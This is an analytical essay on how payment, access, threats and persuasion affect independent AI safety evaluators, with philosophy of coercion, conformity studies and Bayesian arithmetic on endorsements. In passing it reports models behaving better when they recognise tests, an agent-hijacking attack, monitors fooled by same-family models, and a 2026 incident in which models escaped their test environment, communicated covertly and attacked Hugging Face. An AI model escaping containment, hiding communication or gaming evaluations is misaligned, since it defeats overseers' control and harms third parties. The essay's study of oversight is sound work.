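# Pressure on AI auditors and safety researchers: how threats and incentives affect independent evaluation

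## Who checks AI safety claims and what pressure on them means

Companies that build advanced AI systems make public statements about how safe those systems are. Outsiders can rarely check these statements because most of the evidence (unreleased models, training data, internal test results, records of who decided what) is held inside the companies. The public therefore relies on people who can see some of that evidence, namely the companies' own safety researchers and, increasingly, outside organisations that test the systems or review the company's evidence. But the company under examination often controls what these people need, including their pay, access, permission to publish and next job.

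A safety claim is a developer's statement that a system, or the way the developer manages it, keeps a named risk acceptably low. An evaluator is a person or organisation that tests a system or reviews the evidence for such a claim, and is usually called an auditor when comparing a company's practices with a standard. An endorsement is an evaluator's statement that the evidence supports the claim, while an adverse finding states that the claim is false or that the evidence does not support it. Most of the dispute concerns "frontier" systems, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

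### From internal test to release

One example of a safety claim, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, is that a model "cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". Company staff first measure what the model can do. They might ask it about the laboratory protocols that experts regard as the bottleneck for a would-be weapon maker. If the model stays below the company's danger threshold, the claim rests on those tests. If it crosses the threshold, staff add safeguards, such as making the model refuse certain requests, then test whether they hold and judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to proceed. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process as a cycle of testing, fixing and more testing before the decision to release.

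An outside evaluator can come in at any of these steps. It may check the company's work by re-running tests, asking whether they measure the right thing, or following the reasoning from result to conclusion. It may challenge the same claim with its own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. Or it may only supply specialists the company lacks, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as less about evaluating claims than about adding expertise and capacity. So a company's report may name an outside organisation even if nobody outside the company checked its conclusion.

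When the company releases the model, it often publishes a "system card", a report that mentions evaluation results. NPR found that it can be hard to tell from the card how the testers reached those results. Some evaluators publish their own full reports. In one, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its assessment and got four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

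Even with enough time, tests seldom settle whether a safety claim is true. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the specific test settings. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Reviewers also have to avoid treating a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence that the danger is absent. Evaluators therefore have to judge how hard to push, when to stop, and whether to write "we found no sign of" or "we could not rule out". Pressure can influence those choices even if nobody falsifies the results.

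### Who does the checking

Company safety staff see more than other evaluators because they know the systems, work near the people who make the decisions, and run the first tests of nearly every safety claim. They also depend on the company for their salary, equity, colleagues and professional standing.

The best-known outside evaluators are nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began in 2022 under Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and it measures how far AI agents can get on long tasks without human help. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* traces METR's origin to the evaluation team of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce studies model behaviour, and its head of governance chairs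 an industry group for evaluators. These groups can exist without company money. METR reports that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses "significant free tokens" (free use of their models). But the groups do need access to unreleased systems, which only the developer can grant.

Commercial firms range from start-ups such as Vals AI, which builds tests of how models perform on industry-specific tasks, to Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. These firms need customers, and AI companies are obvious ones. Accenture evaluates Anthropic's models while another part of the firm promotes Anthropic's tools to large companies.

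Government institutes bring powers and expertise that private groups lack, notably in national security. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received early access to ChatGPT Agent and later found two new security holes in it. CAISI combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents to build an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI published this serious adverse result, but its participation was voluntary, so even a government institute worked at the company's invitation. Such institutes also answer to politicians, who may want the industry to grow.

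Academics have the weakest ties to AI companies and usually the least access to their internal information. Brundage and colleagues note that most third-party assessments still use only public information and public products, which leaves open whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They propose four levels of assurance. Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels, and could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible. An endorsement today therefore usually carries the unstated condition that what the company showed the evaluator was accurate and complete enough.

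### Independence and the means of pressure

An evaluator is independent in fact when outside influence does not affect its judgement, and independent in appearance when an informed outsider would believe that it doesn't. An evaluator can have one kind of independence without the other. Someone with no financial tie to a company may still go easy on it in the hope of a job there, without anyone noticing, and a scrupulous evaluator may have ties that look bad.

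METR's case shows how difficult an outside evaluator's position is. It has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and the free computing it receives "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies", that it rents space in a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. It has also said that it decides its own research methods. Disclosure helps readers know where to look for bias, but even readers who believe all of these statements cannot tell whether the ties affected a particular finding.

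Pressure here means anything that makes one conclusion better or worse for the evaluator than another, for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true. It can be unintentional. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, described the effect of voluntary access in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*: "you have to stay on their good side." A company or government can apply pressure in six main ways.

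- Payment: a client can hire an evaluator, renew the contract or let it lapse, and Anthropic pays directly for Accenture's evaluation work.
- Access: the developer chooses which models, documents and employees the evaluator sees, and for how long.
- Publication rights: a contract can require the company's approval before anything appears, or let the company strike material out. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.
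- Employment: a company can promote, sideline or dismiss its own researchers. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, citing its rules on sensitive information, while two of them believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators.
- Legal action: a lawsuit or a subpoena costs a small organisation time and money whatever its outcome, and Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had sent subpoenas to more nonprofits than people had realised.
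- Political attack: officials can investigate an evaluator, and campaigners can urge them to. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered a post with nearly 5 million views that called for Congress to look into METR's alleged financial links to Anthropic, allegations that Protos had not verified.

### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated environment during safety testing. They found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, for several days. Hundreds of agents eventually took part. Other disclosures followed, including the hacking of an Australian government website. By November, California had sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of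 control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

The breach weakened the case for the usual arrangement, in which outsiders test a finished model shortly before its release, because the model that caused the harm was still in internal testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued that public release was no longer the barrier that mattered, since a capable misaligned model could do damage during training or in internal tests. If he is right, evaluators have to work inside the company and start earlier.

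Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something close to that on 12 September, three days after one of the company's researchers resigned over existential fears about its work. In an essay calling for slower AI development, he committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal systems and staff. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei wrote that they would verify that Anthropic kept to its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted the same day that independent evaluators with employee-like access were "a great idea, and we will do the same" (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development*, 2026).

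Both companies had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, though OpenAI was holding off on a listing that year. An adverse finding that reaches investors just before a share sale could be expensive, and everyone in the negotiations would know that.

Critics also worried that auditors given a badge and a desk at a company could become too close to its staff to criticise them freely. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, gave the example of Friday-night drinks with staff, through which the people an auditor ought to criticise become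 something like friends. Yet Chiodo also insisted that auditors need access to people more than to documents. It is hard to give evaluators that access without also making it awkward for them to report what they find.

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, engage "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess it too, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". AP's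 *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that some of these steps were already under way or promised, and the computer scientist Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith.

The accord is weaker than the September pledges on auditor access, because a company can engage an external auditor without giving that auditor anything like an employee's access. Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team on 15 October. OpenAI named four outside assessors on 16 November and cited the accord, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that many researchers thought the terms fell short of what Altman had promised.

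### A small field beside very large companies

These promises depend on small organisations. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimated that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR, perhaps the most prominent, had fewer than 50 full-time staff in the autumn of 2026, according to CNBC (2026). But in August it announced around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 within the year and raised $40 million.

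Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. METR's $71 million is less than 0.01% of that. The ratio is only a rough guide to bargaining power, because it compares a budget with a valuation, but other comparisons also show a large gap. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Spread evenly, each company's investment would be at least $200 million a year, about fifteen times what METR received in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

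More money would not quickly fix this, because qualified people are scarce too. Barnes said that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for evaluators who have expertise in frontier models and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Each requirement is sensible, but together they rule out many of the people best able to do the work, since much of the expertise comes from working at or alongside the companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has also worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that evaluators need real expertise, which will probably mean "their paths, their careers have crossed" with those of the people they assess.

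## How coercion, incentives and persuasion differ in their effect on acceptance

Suppose a developer claims that its new model's safeguards stop users from getting useful help with biological weapons. A small nonprofit tests the claim and finds several prompts that get past the safeguards, so its lead evaluator drafts a negative report. The developer would prefer an endorsement. It could (a) show her new test data on an improved version of the safeguards, (b) offer her a contract to evaluate the next two models if the report is favorable, or (c) tell her that she will lose access to unreleased models if it isn't.

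An auditor might endorse a claim after seeing new data, being offered a contract, or being warned that she could lose access. The data are persuasion, because they bear on whether the claim is true. The contract is an incentive if she gets it only for reaching a certain conclusion, and the warning is coercion, because it threatens to make her worse off if she refuses. A reader would have trouble telling which of these led to her endorsement. Compliance means saying or doing what someone asks, and acceptance means believing the claim. She may comply in all three cases without accepting the claim in all three.

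### Threats, offers and the baseline

Modern philosophical work on coercion mostly starts from "Coercion", a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. He explained coercion through the wider idea of a proposal, which Çakır summarises as covering both threats and offers. Nozick began with conditions he took from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Roughly, one person coerces another not to do something if the first threatens a consequence that makes the act much less attractive, intending to stop it, and the second holds back at least partly because of the threat. A successful bluff also meets these conditions, so a developer can coerce an evaluator into silence by hinting at a lawsuit it would never file.

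Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing the proposal with the normal and expected course of events. A threat makes the consequences of refusing worse than they would have been, and an offer makes the consequences of agreeing better. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* describes this comparison with a "baseline", the situation before the proposal, as typical of later accounts. If our evaluator turns down the contract, she is in the same position as before the offer, but if she defies the warning about access, she loses something she expected to keep.

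But "expected" can mean what people predict will happen or what they think ought to happen, and Nozick recognized that the two can differ. In one of his examples, an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. In another, an addict's regular dealer says that today he will hand over the drugs only if the addict beats someone up. The dealer has no duty to sell drugs, yet his proposal looks like a threat, whereas the same proposal from a stranger looks like an offer. Nozick tentatively suggested using whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which makes both the owner's and the dealer's proposals threats.

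Withdrawing access is much like the dealer's case. On Nozick's suggestion, making continued access depend on a favourable finding is a threat, even if the developer never had to grant access. Developers usually give evaluators early access voluntarily, so one can argue that a developer that stops is only ending a favour. But by then the evaluator may have hired staff and promised funders results, assuming that access would continue.

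This can't mean that a developer who shares one model must share every later one. If it cuts off all outside evaluators after a security breach, our evaluator loses just as much, but she isn't being coerced, because nothing she wrote would have changed the decision. Nozick also separated threats from warnings. An employer who tells workers that a union would bankrupt the firm may only be predicting what will happen, while one who would close the factory to punish them is making a threat. The two are hard to tell apart from outside. "Our lawyers will probably end the programme if you publish this" could be either, and an evaluator who needs the access has the same reason to give way in both cases.

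Philosophers still disagree about where to set the baseline. David Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* notes that some would object to Nozick's later view, which sets it only by people's prior rights. Zimmerman himself thought that even an offer can coerce if the person making it is also keeping the other from a better alternative. That might describe a developer that bans unauthorised testing of its products and then offers permission on condition that it controls the report.

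The evaluator might wish that nobody had mentioned the contract. Even if she ignores it, she will appear less independent because an endorsement will now look bought. This complicates Nozick's view that a rational person would normally be glad to receive an offer and would rather not receive a threat.

### Why force gives no evidence

Whether the warning about access counts as coercion matters for blame, and sometimes for law, but it doesn't affect whether the safeguards work. The threat gives the evaluator a practical reason to write "the evidence supports the claim", because writing it would protect her organisation. It gives her no reason to believe the claim, because such a reason would have to be connected with how the model behaves, and cancelling her login would not change that.

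Say she gives the claim a 30% chance of being true. If the developer would be equally likely to threaten her whether the claim were true or false, the threat should leave her estimate unchanged. A threat might even lower it, because a developer with convincing data could have shown her the data. A test result that is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false should move her odds from 3 to 7 to 12 to 7, raising her estimate to about 63%. The contract, however large, is also no evidence about the safeguards unless the developer would be more willing to offer it when they work.

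John Locke based an argument for religious toleration partly on this difference between force and evidence. In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), he wrote that the magistrate's power "consists only in outward force", while true religion consists in the inward persuasion of the mind. People can't change their beliefs on command, even if they want to. A government that punishes dissenters may therefore make them attend church without saving their souls. Locke had no objection to magistrates reasoning with people, only to their adding penalties.

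Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, replied the following year in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd*. He agreed that force cannot convince anybody by itself, but argued that it can serve the truth "indirectly and at a distance". He thought most people pick up their religion from education, admiration for certain people and worldly interest, and then study only their own side's arguments. They won't examine the other side if someone merely asks them to. A moderate penalty might make them consider reasons they would otherwise have ignored, and those reasons would then convince them.

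Proast wanted only enough force to get ordinary people to weigh the question carefully. He thought that burning, maiming and imprisoning people usually had the opposite effect. The victims conclude that a religion that treats them this way must be false, and onlookers begin to sympathise, reasoning that nobody would suffer so much for a belief they could easily renounce unless they were sure of it. A company that dismisses a researcher over a critical finding could face the same problem, since the researcher's willingness to lose the job may make the finding more credible.

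In our case, the developer could take the indirect route by telling the evaluator that she will keep her access only if her team spends a week going through the new data with the developer's engineers. She might resent this and still come away honestly convinced. Pascal had a similar idea, according to an Oxford University Press publication. He thought that people can't simply decide to believe, but that they can go to Mass and mix with believers, and faith might follow.

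Locke replied that the penalties Proast defended weren't really aimed at getting people to think. In *A third letter for toleration* he pointed out that the authorities "have done with Force" once a person conforms to the national church, and that there is "nothing easier, than to profess in Words". Officials can see whether someone attends church but not whether they have weighed the arguments, so in practice they spare anyone who attends, including people who have never examined anything. Developers are in much the same position, because they can read an evaluator's draft but can't see what she thinks. If a developer stops applying pressure as soon as the draft becomes favourable, the pressure was aimed at getting a favourable draft, even if the developer says it wanted her to look at the evidence.

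Modern philosophers have mostly sided with Proast on the narrower question of whether force can affect belief. Waldron (1988), in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution*, called Locke's argument "inadequate and unconvincing". We can't believe at will, but we can choose what to read and whom to listen to, and a government can influence those choices by banning some books and requiring others. Others read Locke differently. *Lockean toleration and the victim's perspective* argues that Locke's case rests on how badly victims react to persecution, and Bou‐Habib (2003), in *Locke, Sincerity and the Rationality of Persecution*, holds that Locke's main point was that coercion cannot give people the right intentions. Tate (2010), in *Locke, Rationality and Persecution*, thinks Waldron and Bou‐Habib are both wrong.

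I don't think anything in this dispute rescues the idea that belief is safe from pressure.

Threatening an evaluator to get her signature gives her no new reason to believe what she is signing, but a developer may well change her mind by deciding which results she sees.

### What people believe after they give in

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman distinguished three processes in *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958) to explain when social influence lasts. People comply when they go along with someone to gain a reward or avoid a punishment. They identify when they take on a view because it is part of a relationship they value. They do believe the view, but the belief depends on the relationship. They internalise a view when it fits their own values and their understanding of the world.

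Kelman tested this on Black first-year students at a college in a US border state, shortly before the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954. They heard a recorded interview in which a speaker argued that some Black colleges should stay all-Black even if the Court ended segregation, a position most of the students opposed. Some students heard the speaker presented as the head of a foundation that funded their college and told that he would withdraw its grants from any college whose students disagreed with him. Others heard him presented as an attractive representative of their own group, or as an expert on the subject.

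The students answered three questionnaires. They signed the first, believing the speaker would see it. The other two were anonymous, one filled in straight afterwards and the other one or two weeks later in a different setting. Students who had heard the foundation head tended to agree with him only on the first. The attractive speaker's influence lasted into the second and had faded by the third, while the expert's showed up on all three. The foundation head did to the students almost exactly what our developer does when it threatens access, and his influence disappeared once they no longer expected him to see their answers. But this is one experiment about a question of policy, so it doesn't show how far a trained evaluator would bend on a question of fact.

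In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), Solomon Asch asked groups of male students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, a question with an obvious right answer. All but one student in each group were working with Asch, and on 12 of the 18 comparisons they all gave the same wrong answer. The remaining student answered near the end. The 123 students tested this way gave wrong answers on 36.8% of those 12 comparisons, against 0.7% for 37 students who judged the lines without hearing a group.

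When Asch let 14 students write their answers down while the others still spoke aloud, errors fell to 12.5%. This suggests much of the yielding was compliance. But the group was small, and all but one assumed the experimenter would compare their written answers with the majority's, so the answers weren't fully private.

Asch's interviews give a better idea of what the students believed. Some had seen the lines correctly throughout and gave the wrong answer to avoid standing out. Others decided that the group had to be right. One was "visually sure I was right" but "judged that I certainly was wrong". A very few seemed not to realise that they had yielded. The British Psychological Society notes that textbooks often leave out these interviews and the finding that 95% of the students defied the group at least once.

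Nobody in Asch's experiments threatened the students or paid them to agree with the majority, and Asch thought this affected how they explained themselves. Someone who recants under threat, as Galileo did, can keep the old belief and know why they said otherwise. Asch's students had no such explanation, and he concluded that those who yielded had granted the majority some special authority. If he was right, an evaluator who goes along with a friendly team may find it harder to keep her doubts than one who gives in to an open threat.

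Asch's results give less support to the fear that friendship makes people yield. The students who most often knew the others in their group made errors 33.4% of the time, compared with 43.0% and 39.3% at two other colleges, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Students also didn't yield more as the pressure continued, since the error rate stayed roughly constant in a version with 36 misleading comparisons. However, Asch said he did not know what effect intimacy had, and his sessions were short, whereas an embedded evaluator may share an office with company staff for months.

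### False evidence and small rewards

Pressure can change belief more when it comes with apparent evidence. In *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996), Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel warned 75 students not to touch one key, then had them type letters on a computer at a slow or fast pace. The computer crashed, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. None of the students had, and at first they denied it. In half the sessions, a confederate claimed to have seen the student press it. The experimenter then asked the students to sign a confession and said that the lead researcher would telephone them about it.

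Overall, 69% signed. A second confederate outside the room, posing as the next participant, then asked them what had happened, to find out what they believed. In these apparently private conversations, 28% of all the students accepted that they had pressed the key, and 9% invented details about how they had done it. So fewer than half of those who signed seem to have believed their confession. The share of students who signed rose from 35% when the pace was slow and there was no witness to 100% when the pace was fast and there was a witness, and the share who believed their confession rose from zero to 65%.

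*Police-Induced Confessions* (Kassin et al., 2025) reports that false evidence had the same effect in later studies, including one in which participants were told that confessing would cost them money. In another, researchers showed participants video doctored to make them appear to steal from a gambling game's bank. All confessed, and most came to believe they were guilty. A meta-analysis found that the odds of a false confession were nearly three times as high with false evidence as with direct questioning.

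An evaluator with detailed logs has better evidence of what happened than a student trying to remember a keystroke. But safety tests often leave room for doubt, and evaluators may have only a few days, as SecureBio did. If a company's engineer confidently tells an evaluator that a fault in her test software caused her successful attack, she may believe it without having time to check.

The same research also covers implied incentives. Interrogators sometimes sympathise with a suspect or play down the offence without promising anything. People who read transcripts of such interrogations expected the suspect to get a lighter sentence, as if the detective had promised one. In experiments, the tactic raised the rate of true confessions and raised the rate of false ones even more. A developer can likewise imply that a contract depends on the findings by praising the evaluator's "constructive"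 work and mentioning next year's budget in the same meeting.

Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith found in a 1959 experiment that a smaller reward had a larger effect on belief. They had male students spend an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs, then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. An interviewer later asked the students how enjoyable they had found the tasks, on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was +1.35 among those paid $1, −0.05 among those paid $20, and −0.45 among those who had told no lie.

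Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. The students paid $20 had an obvious reason to lie, but those paid only $1 did not and, on this account, eased the discomfort by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so bad. If this carries over to evaluators, a modest favour could change what they sincerely believe more than a large payment they recognise as a bribe.

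Recent evidence makes the dissonance explanation less secure. Dissonance theory predicts that people who freely choose to argue against their own opinion will change their minds more than people who are instructed to, because they can't blame the instruction. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories, using a design based on an experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper. Students wrote an essay against their own opinion on raising tuition fees. Some felt free to refuse the topic, and others were simply told to write about it. The researchers found no significant difference in attitude change between the two groups.

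Both groups still ended up with different attitudes from students who wrote a neutral essay. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers said this result tended to support the theory's core hypothesis. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people partly persuade themselves while thinking up arguments. The study didn't vary payment, so it didn't directly test the $1 result. For evaluators, the finding about writing may matter more than the one about choice. Someone who spends a week drafting the best case for a safety claim may believe it a little more by the end, whether she volunteered or her manager told her to.

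### The evaluator's three possible endorsements

If the developer shows our evaluator new data, her statement should change only as far as the data justify. She might endorse the claim for the improved safeguards and keep her adverse finding about the old ones. Her belief changes along with her statement and doesn't depend on the developer watching her, so it should last after the project ends. She should also change her mind again if another team breaks the new safeguards. But misleading data could convince her just as firmly. She can reduce that risk by getting the raw results and running her own prompts, which is hard without the developer's permission.

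The contract may have a subtler effect on her report. She might keep every number but replace "we could not rule out" with "we found no sign of". If she knows that she is doing this for the money, Kelman's findings suggest that her private view will not change. But she may not know, because the new wording is also defensible, and experiments on auditors suggest that payment can bias judgement without the auditor noticing. Writing several pages in defence of the softer conclusion could then change her belief further. When the contract ends, she no longer has that reason to please the developer, but the published report will remain, and so may any change in her belief.

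The threat to end her access probably produces the largest gap between what she says and what she believes. She may sign an endorsement that she thinks is false, or agree to publish nothing. Her doubts are likely to survive, and resentment may strengthen them. If she later finds another source of funding or leaves the field, she might say what she thought. But the pressure may last a long time, because the developer can renew the threat with every new model. The students in Kelman's experiment escaped the foundation head's attention as soon as they answered anonymously, but an evaluator who publishes under her own name can't escape the developer's.

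An investigator who later interviewed the threatened evaluator in confidence might quickly learn that she never believed her endorsement. Interviewing the evaluator who hoped for a contract would reveal much less if she sincerely defended hers.

### True arguments from someone with power

The hardest case to classify combines persuasion with power. Suppose the developer's head of safety, who also decides which evaluators get access, presents the new data. Every figure is accurate, the argument is good, and the evaluator changes her mind. Neither of them mentions access to the next model, but wanting that access may still have influenced her.

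It would be a mistake for her to dismiss the data because of who presented them, since developers often have the best evidence about their own systems. An evaluator who refused to consider that evidence would be like Proast's believers, who reject the other side's case without hearing it. If the data would have convinced her coming from a stranger, she has good grounds for her new belief, even though the person who showed them to her had power over her.

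The power can still affect how she handles the argument. She may ask fewer awkward questions, or stop looking for flaws once she has found a respectable reason to agree. Under Kelman's idea of identification, an embedded evaluator may also come to see the problem as the company's staff do because she likes working with them. In that case, she would start to doubt again a few months after leaving. She could find all of this hard to detect in herself because it would feel like being convinced.

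A colleague who doesn't need access could read the same data separately. If he reaches the same conclusion, her dependence on the developer probably wasn't what changed her mind. If he doesn't, they at least know which parts of the argument to re-examine. He would need to see the full results, because the developer can mislead them both by leaving things out.

Even complete and accurate arguments can bias the record if developers use them on only some evaluators. Locke's complaint about penalties that fell only on dissenters applies here too. Suppose eight of ten evaluators reject a false claim and two endorse it by mistake. The developer asks the eight to spend another week with its engineers and asks nothing more of the other two. Some of the eight will find real errors in their work, and a few may change their conclusions, but nobody looks for the errors in the two endorsements. A developer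 that wanted accurate findings would ask all ten for the extra week.

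## What an endorsement given under pressure is worth as evidence

A reader who doesn't know what pressure lay behind an endorsement can still work out how far to trust it by guessing how often pressure changes what evaluators write, then applying Bayes' rule. Under this rule, the odds that a claim is true given a statement equal the odds before the statement multiplied by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the statement if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

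Say a developer claims that a system is safe, and a reader gives this claim a probability of 0.70, or odds of 7 to 3. An evaluator under no pressure would endorse 95% of safe systems and, by mistake, 20% of unsafe ones. (These figures are invented for illustration.) Her endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. Multiplying 7/3 by 4.75 gives odds of about 11 to 1, so the reader should now give the claim a probability of 0.92.

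Without pressure, the evaluator would write adverse findings about 5% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones. If pressure turns half of the adverse findings in each group into endorsements, she endorses 97.5% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones. The ratio falls to about 1.6 and the probability to 0.79. More generally, if pressure turns a share s of adverse findings into endorsements, the ratio is (0.95 + 0.05s) / (0.20 + 0.80s).

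| Share of adverse findings turned into endorsements | Likelihood ratio of an endorsement | Probability that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 0.89 |
| 25% | 2.4 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.79 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 0.74 |
| All | 1 | 0.70 |

In the last row she endorses everything. She is right 70% of the time, but the reader has learned nothing.

Even slight pressure makes an endorsement much weaker evidence of safety, and the loss is greater for good evaluators than for mediocre ones. Suppose a good evaluator wrongly endorses only 2% of unsafe systems and is 47.5 times as likely to endorse a safe system as an unsafe one. If pressure turns a tenth of her adverse findings into endorsements, she endorses nearly 12% of unsafe systems and that ratio drops to about 8, which removes most of the evidential value her skill added.

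The share s applies to the whole group of evaluators the reader can't tell apart. An evaluator whom nobody has pressured still loses credibility if she looks the same from outside as those who gave way, so appearing independent matters as well as being independent.

### Adverse findings that survive

Without pressure, an adverse finding is 16 times as likely for an unsafe system as for a safe one (80% against 5%), and it lowers the probability of safety from 0.70 to about 0.13. If pressure suppresses half of these findings, the rates fall to 40% and 2.5%, but the ratio is still 16 and the probability of safety after an adverse finding is still about 0.13. A reader who distrusts endorsements therefore has no reason to discount the adverse findings that do appear.

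This holds only if suppression is equally likely to succeed whether or not the system is safe. A company that knows its model is dangerous may fight harder. If it suppresses 80% of adverse findings about unsafe systems and 20% of those about safe ones, the remaining findings cover 16% of unsafe systems and 4% of safe ones. An adverse finding then leaves a 0.37 chance that the system is safe, because more of the remaining findings are false alarms that the company didn't bother to contest. An endorsement leaves a 0.73 chance that the system is safe, which makes it almost worthless as evidence.

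The bias could also go the other way. An evaluator who has repeatedly watched an attack work may refuse to back down, while one with a borderline result may give in, just as the hurried students in the computer-crash experiment gave in more often. With the two percentages swapped, an adverse finding that survives the pressure leaves less than a 0.04 probability that the system is safe, and an endorsement raises that probability to 0.87.

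Evaluators can also have reasons to find fault, such as donors who want alarming results. If such reasons turned a tenth of endorsements into adverse findings, and no company applied pressure, the chance of safety after an adverse finding would be 0.29 instead of 0.13.

### One endorsement out of three

A company can get a similar effect without pressuring anybody. It can ask three evaluators, each as accurate as the one above, and publish any one endorsement. At least one of them will almost certainly endorse a safe system. The chance that all three reject an unsafe system is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512, so the company has a 49% chance of getting an endorsement for it. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2, and the published endorsement raises the probability of safety only to 0.83. With ten evaluators, the probability would rise only to 0.72.

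A reader who could see all three reports would often reach a very different conclusion. Three endorsements would raise the probability above 0.99. Two endorsements and one adverse finding would put it at 0.77, and one endorsement and two adverse findings would put it at 0.04. The company would make the same announcement in each case, and it could be entirely true.

The calculation assumes that the evaluators make their mistakes independently. If they all made the same mistakes, asking three would be like asking one. The published endorsement would be worth 0.92 again, but three published endorsements together would also be worth only 0.92. Evaluators who rely on AI tools could easily share mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it audits will probably have the same blind spots, and that an attack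 that hijacks the system tends to fool a monitor from the same model family.

### What silence means

Companies often publish no outside review. If readers know that a review took place and that the company would have published an endorsement, silence is as strong evidence against safety as an adverse finding, and the probability of safety falls to 0.13.

Readers usually don't know whether a review took place. If safe and unsafe systems are equally likely to be reviewed, and half of them are, silence has a probability of 0.525 for a safe system (no review, or a review that went badly) and 0.90 for an unsafe one. The probability that the system is safe, given silence, is then 0.58. If only one system in ten is reviewed, that probability is 0.68, hardly lower than before the silence. A company that might want to bury a result therefore benefits from keeping the review secret. Readers see the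 same silence when an evaluator quietly withdraws halfway through.

Companies may also use what they already know about a system to decide whether to commission a review. If they commission one for 80% of safe systems and only 20% of unsafe ones, silence lowers the probability that a system is safe to 0.37, even though most of the unsafe systems were never reviewed and so had no report to suppress.

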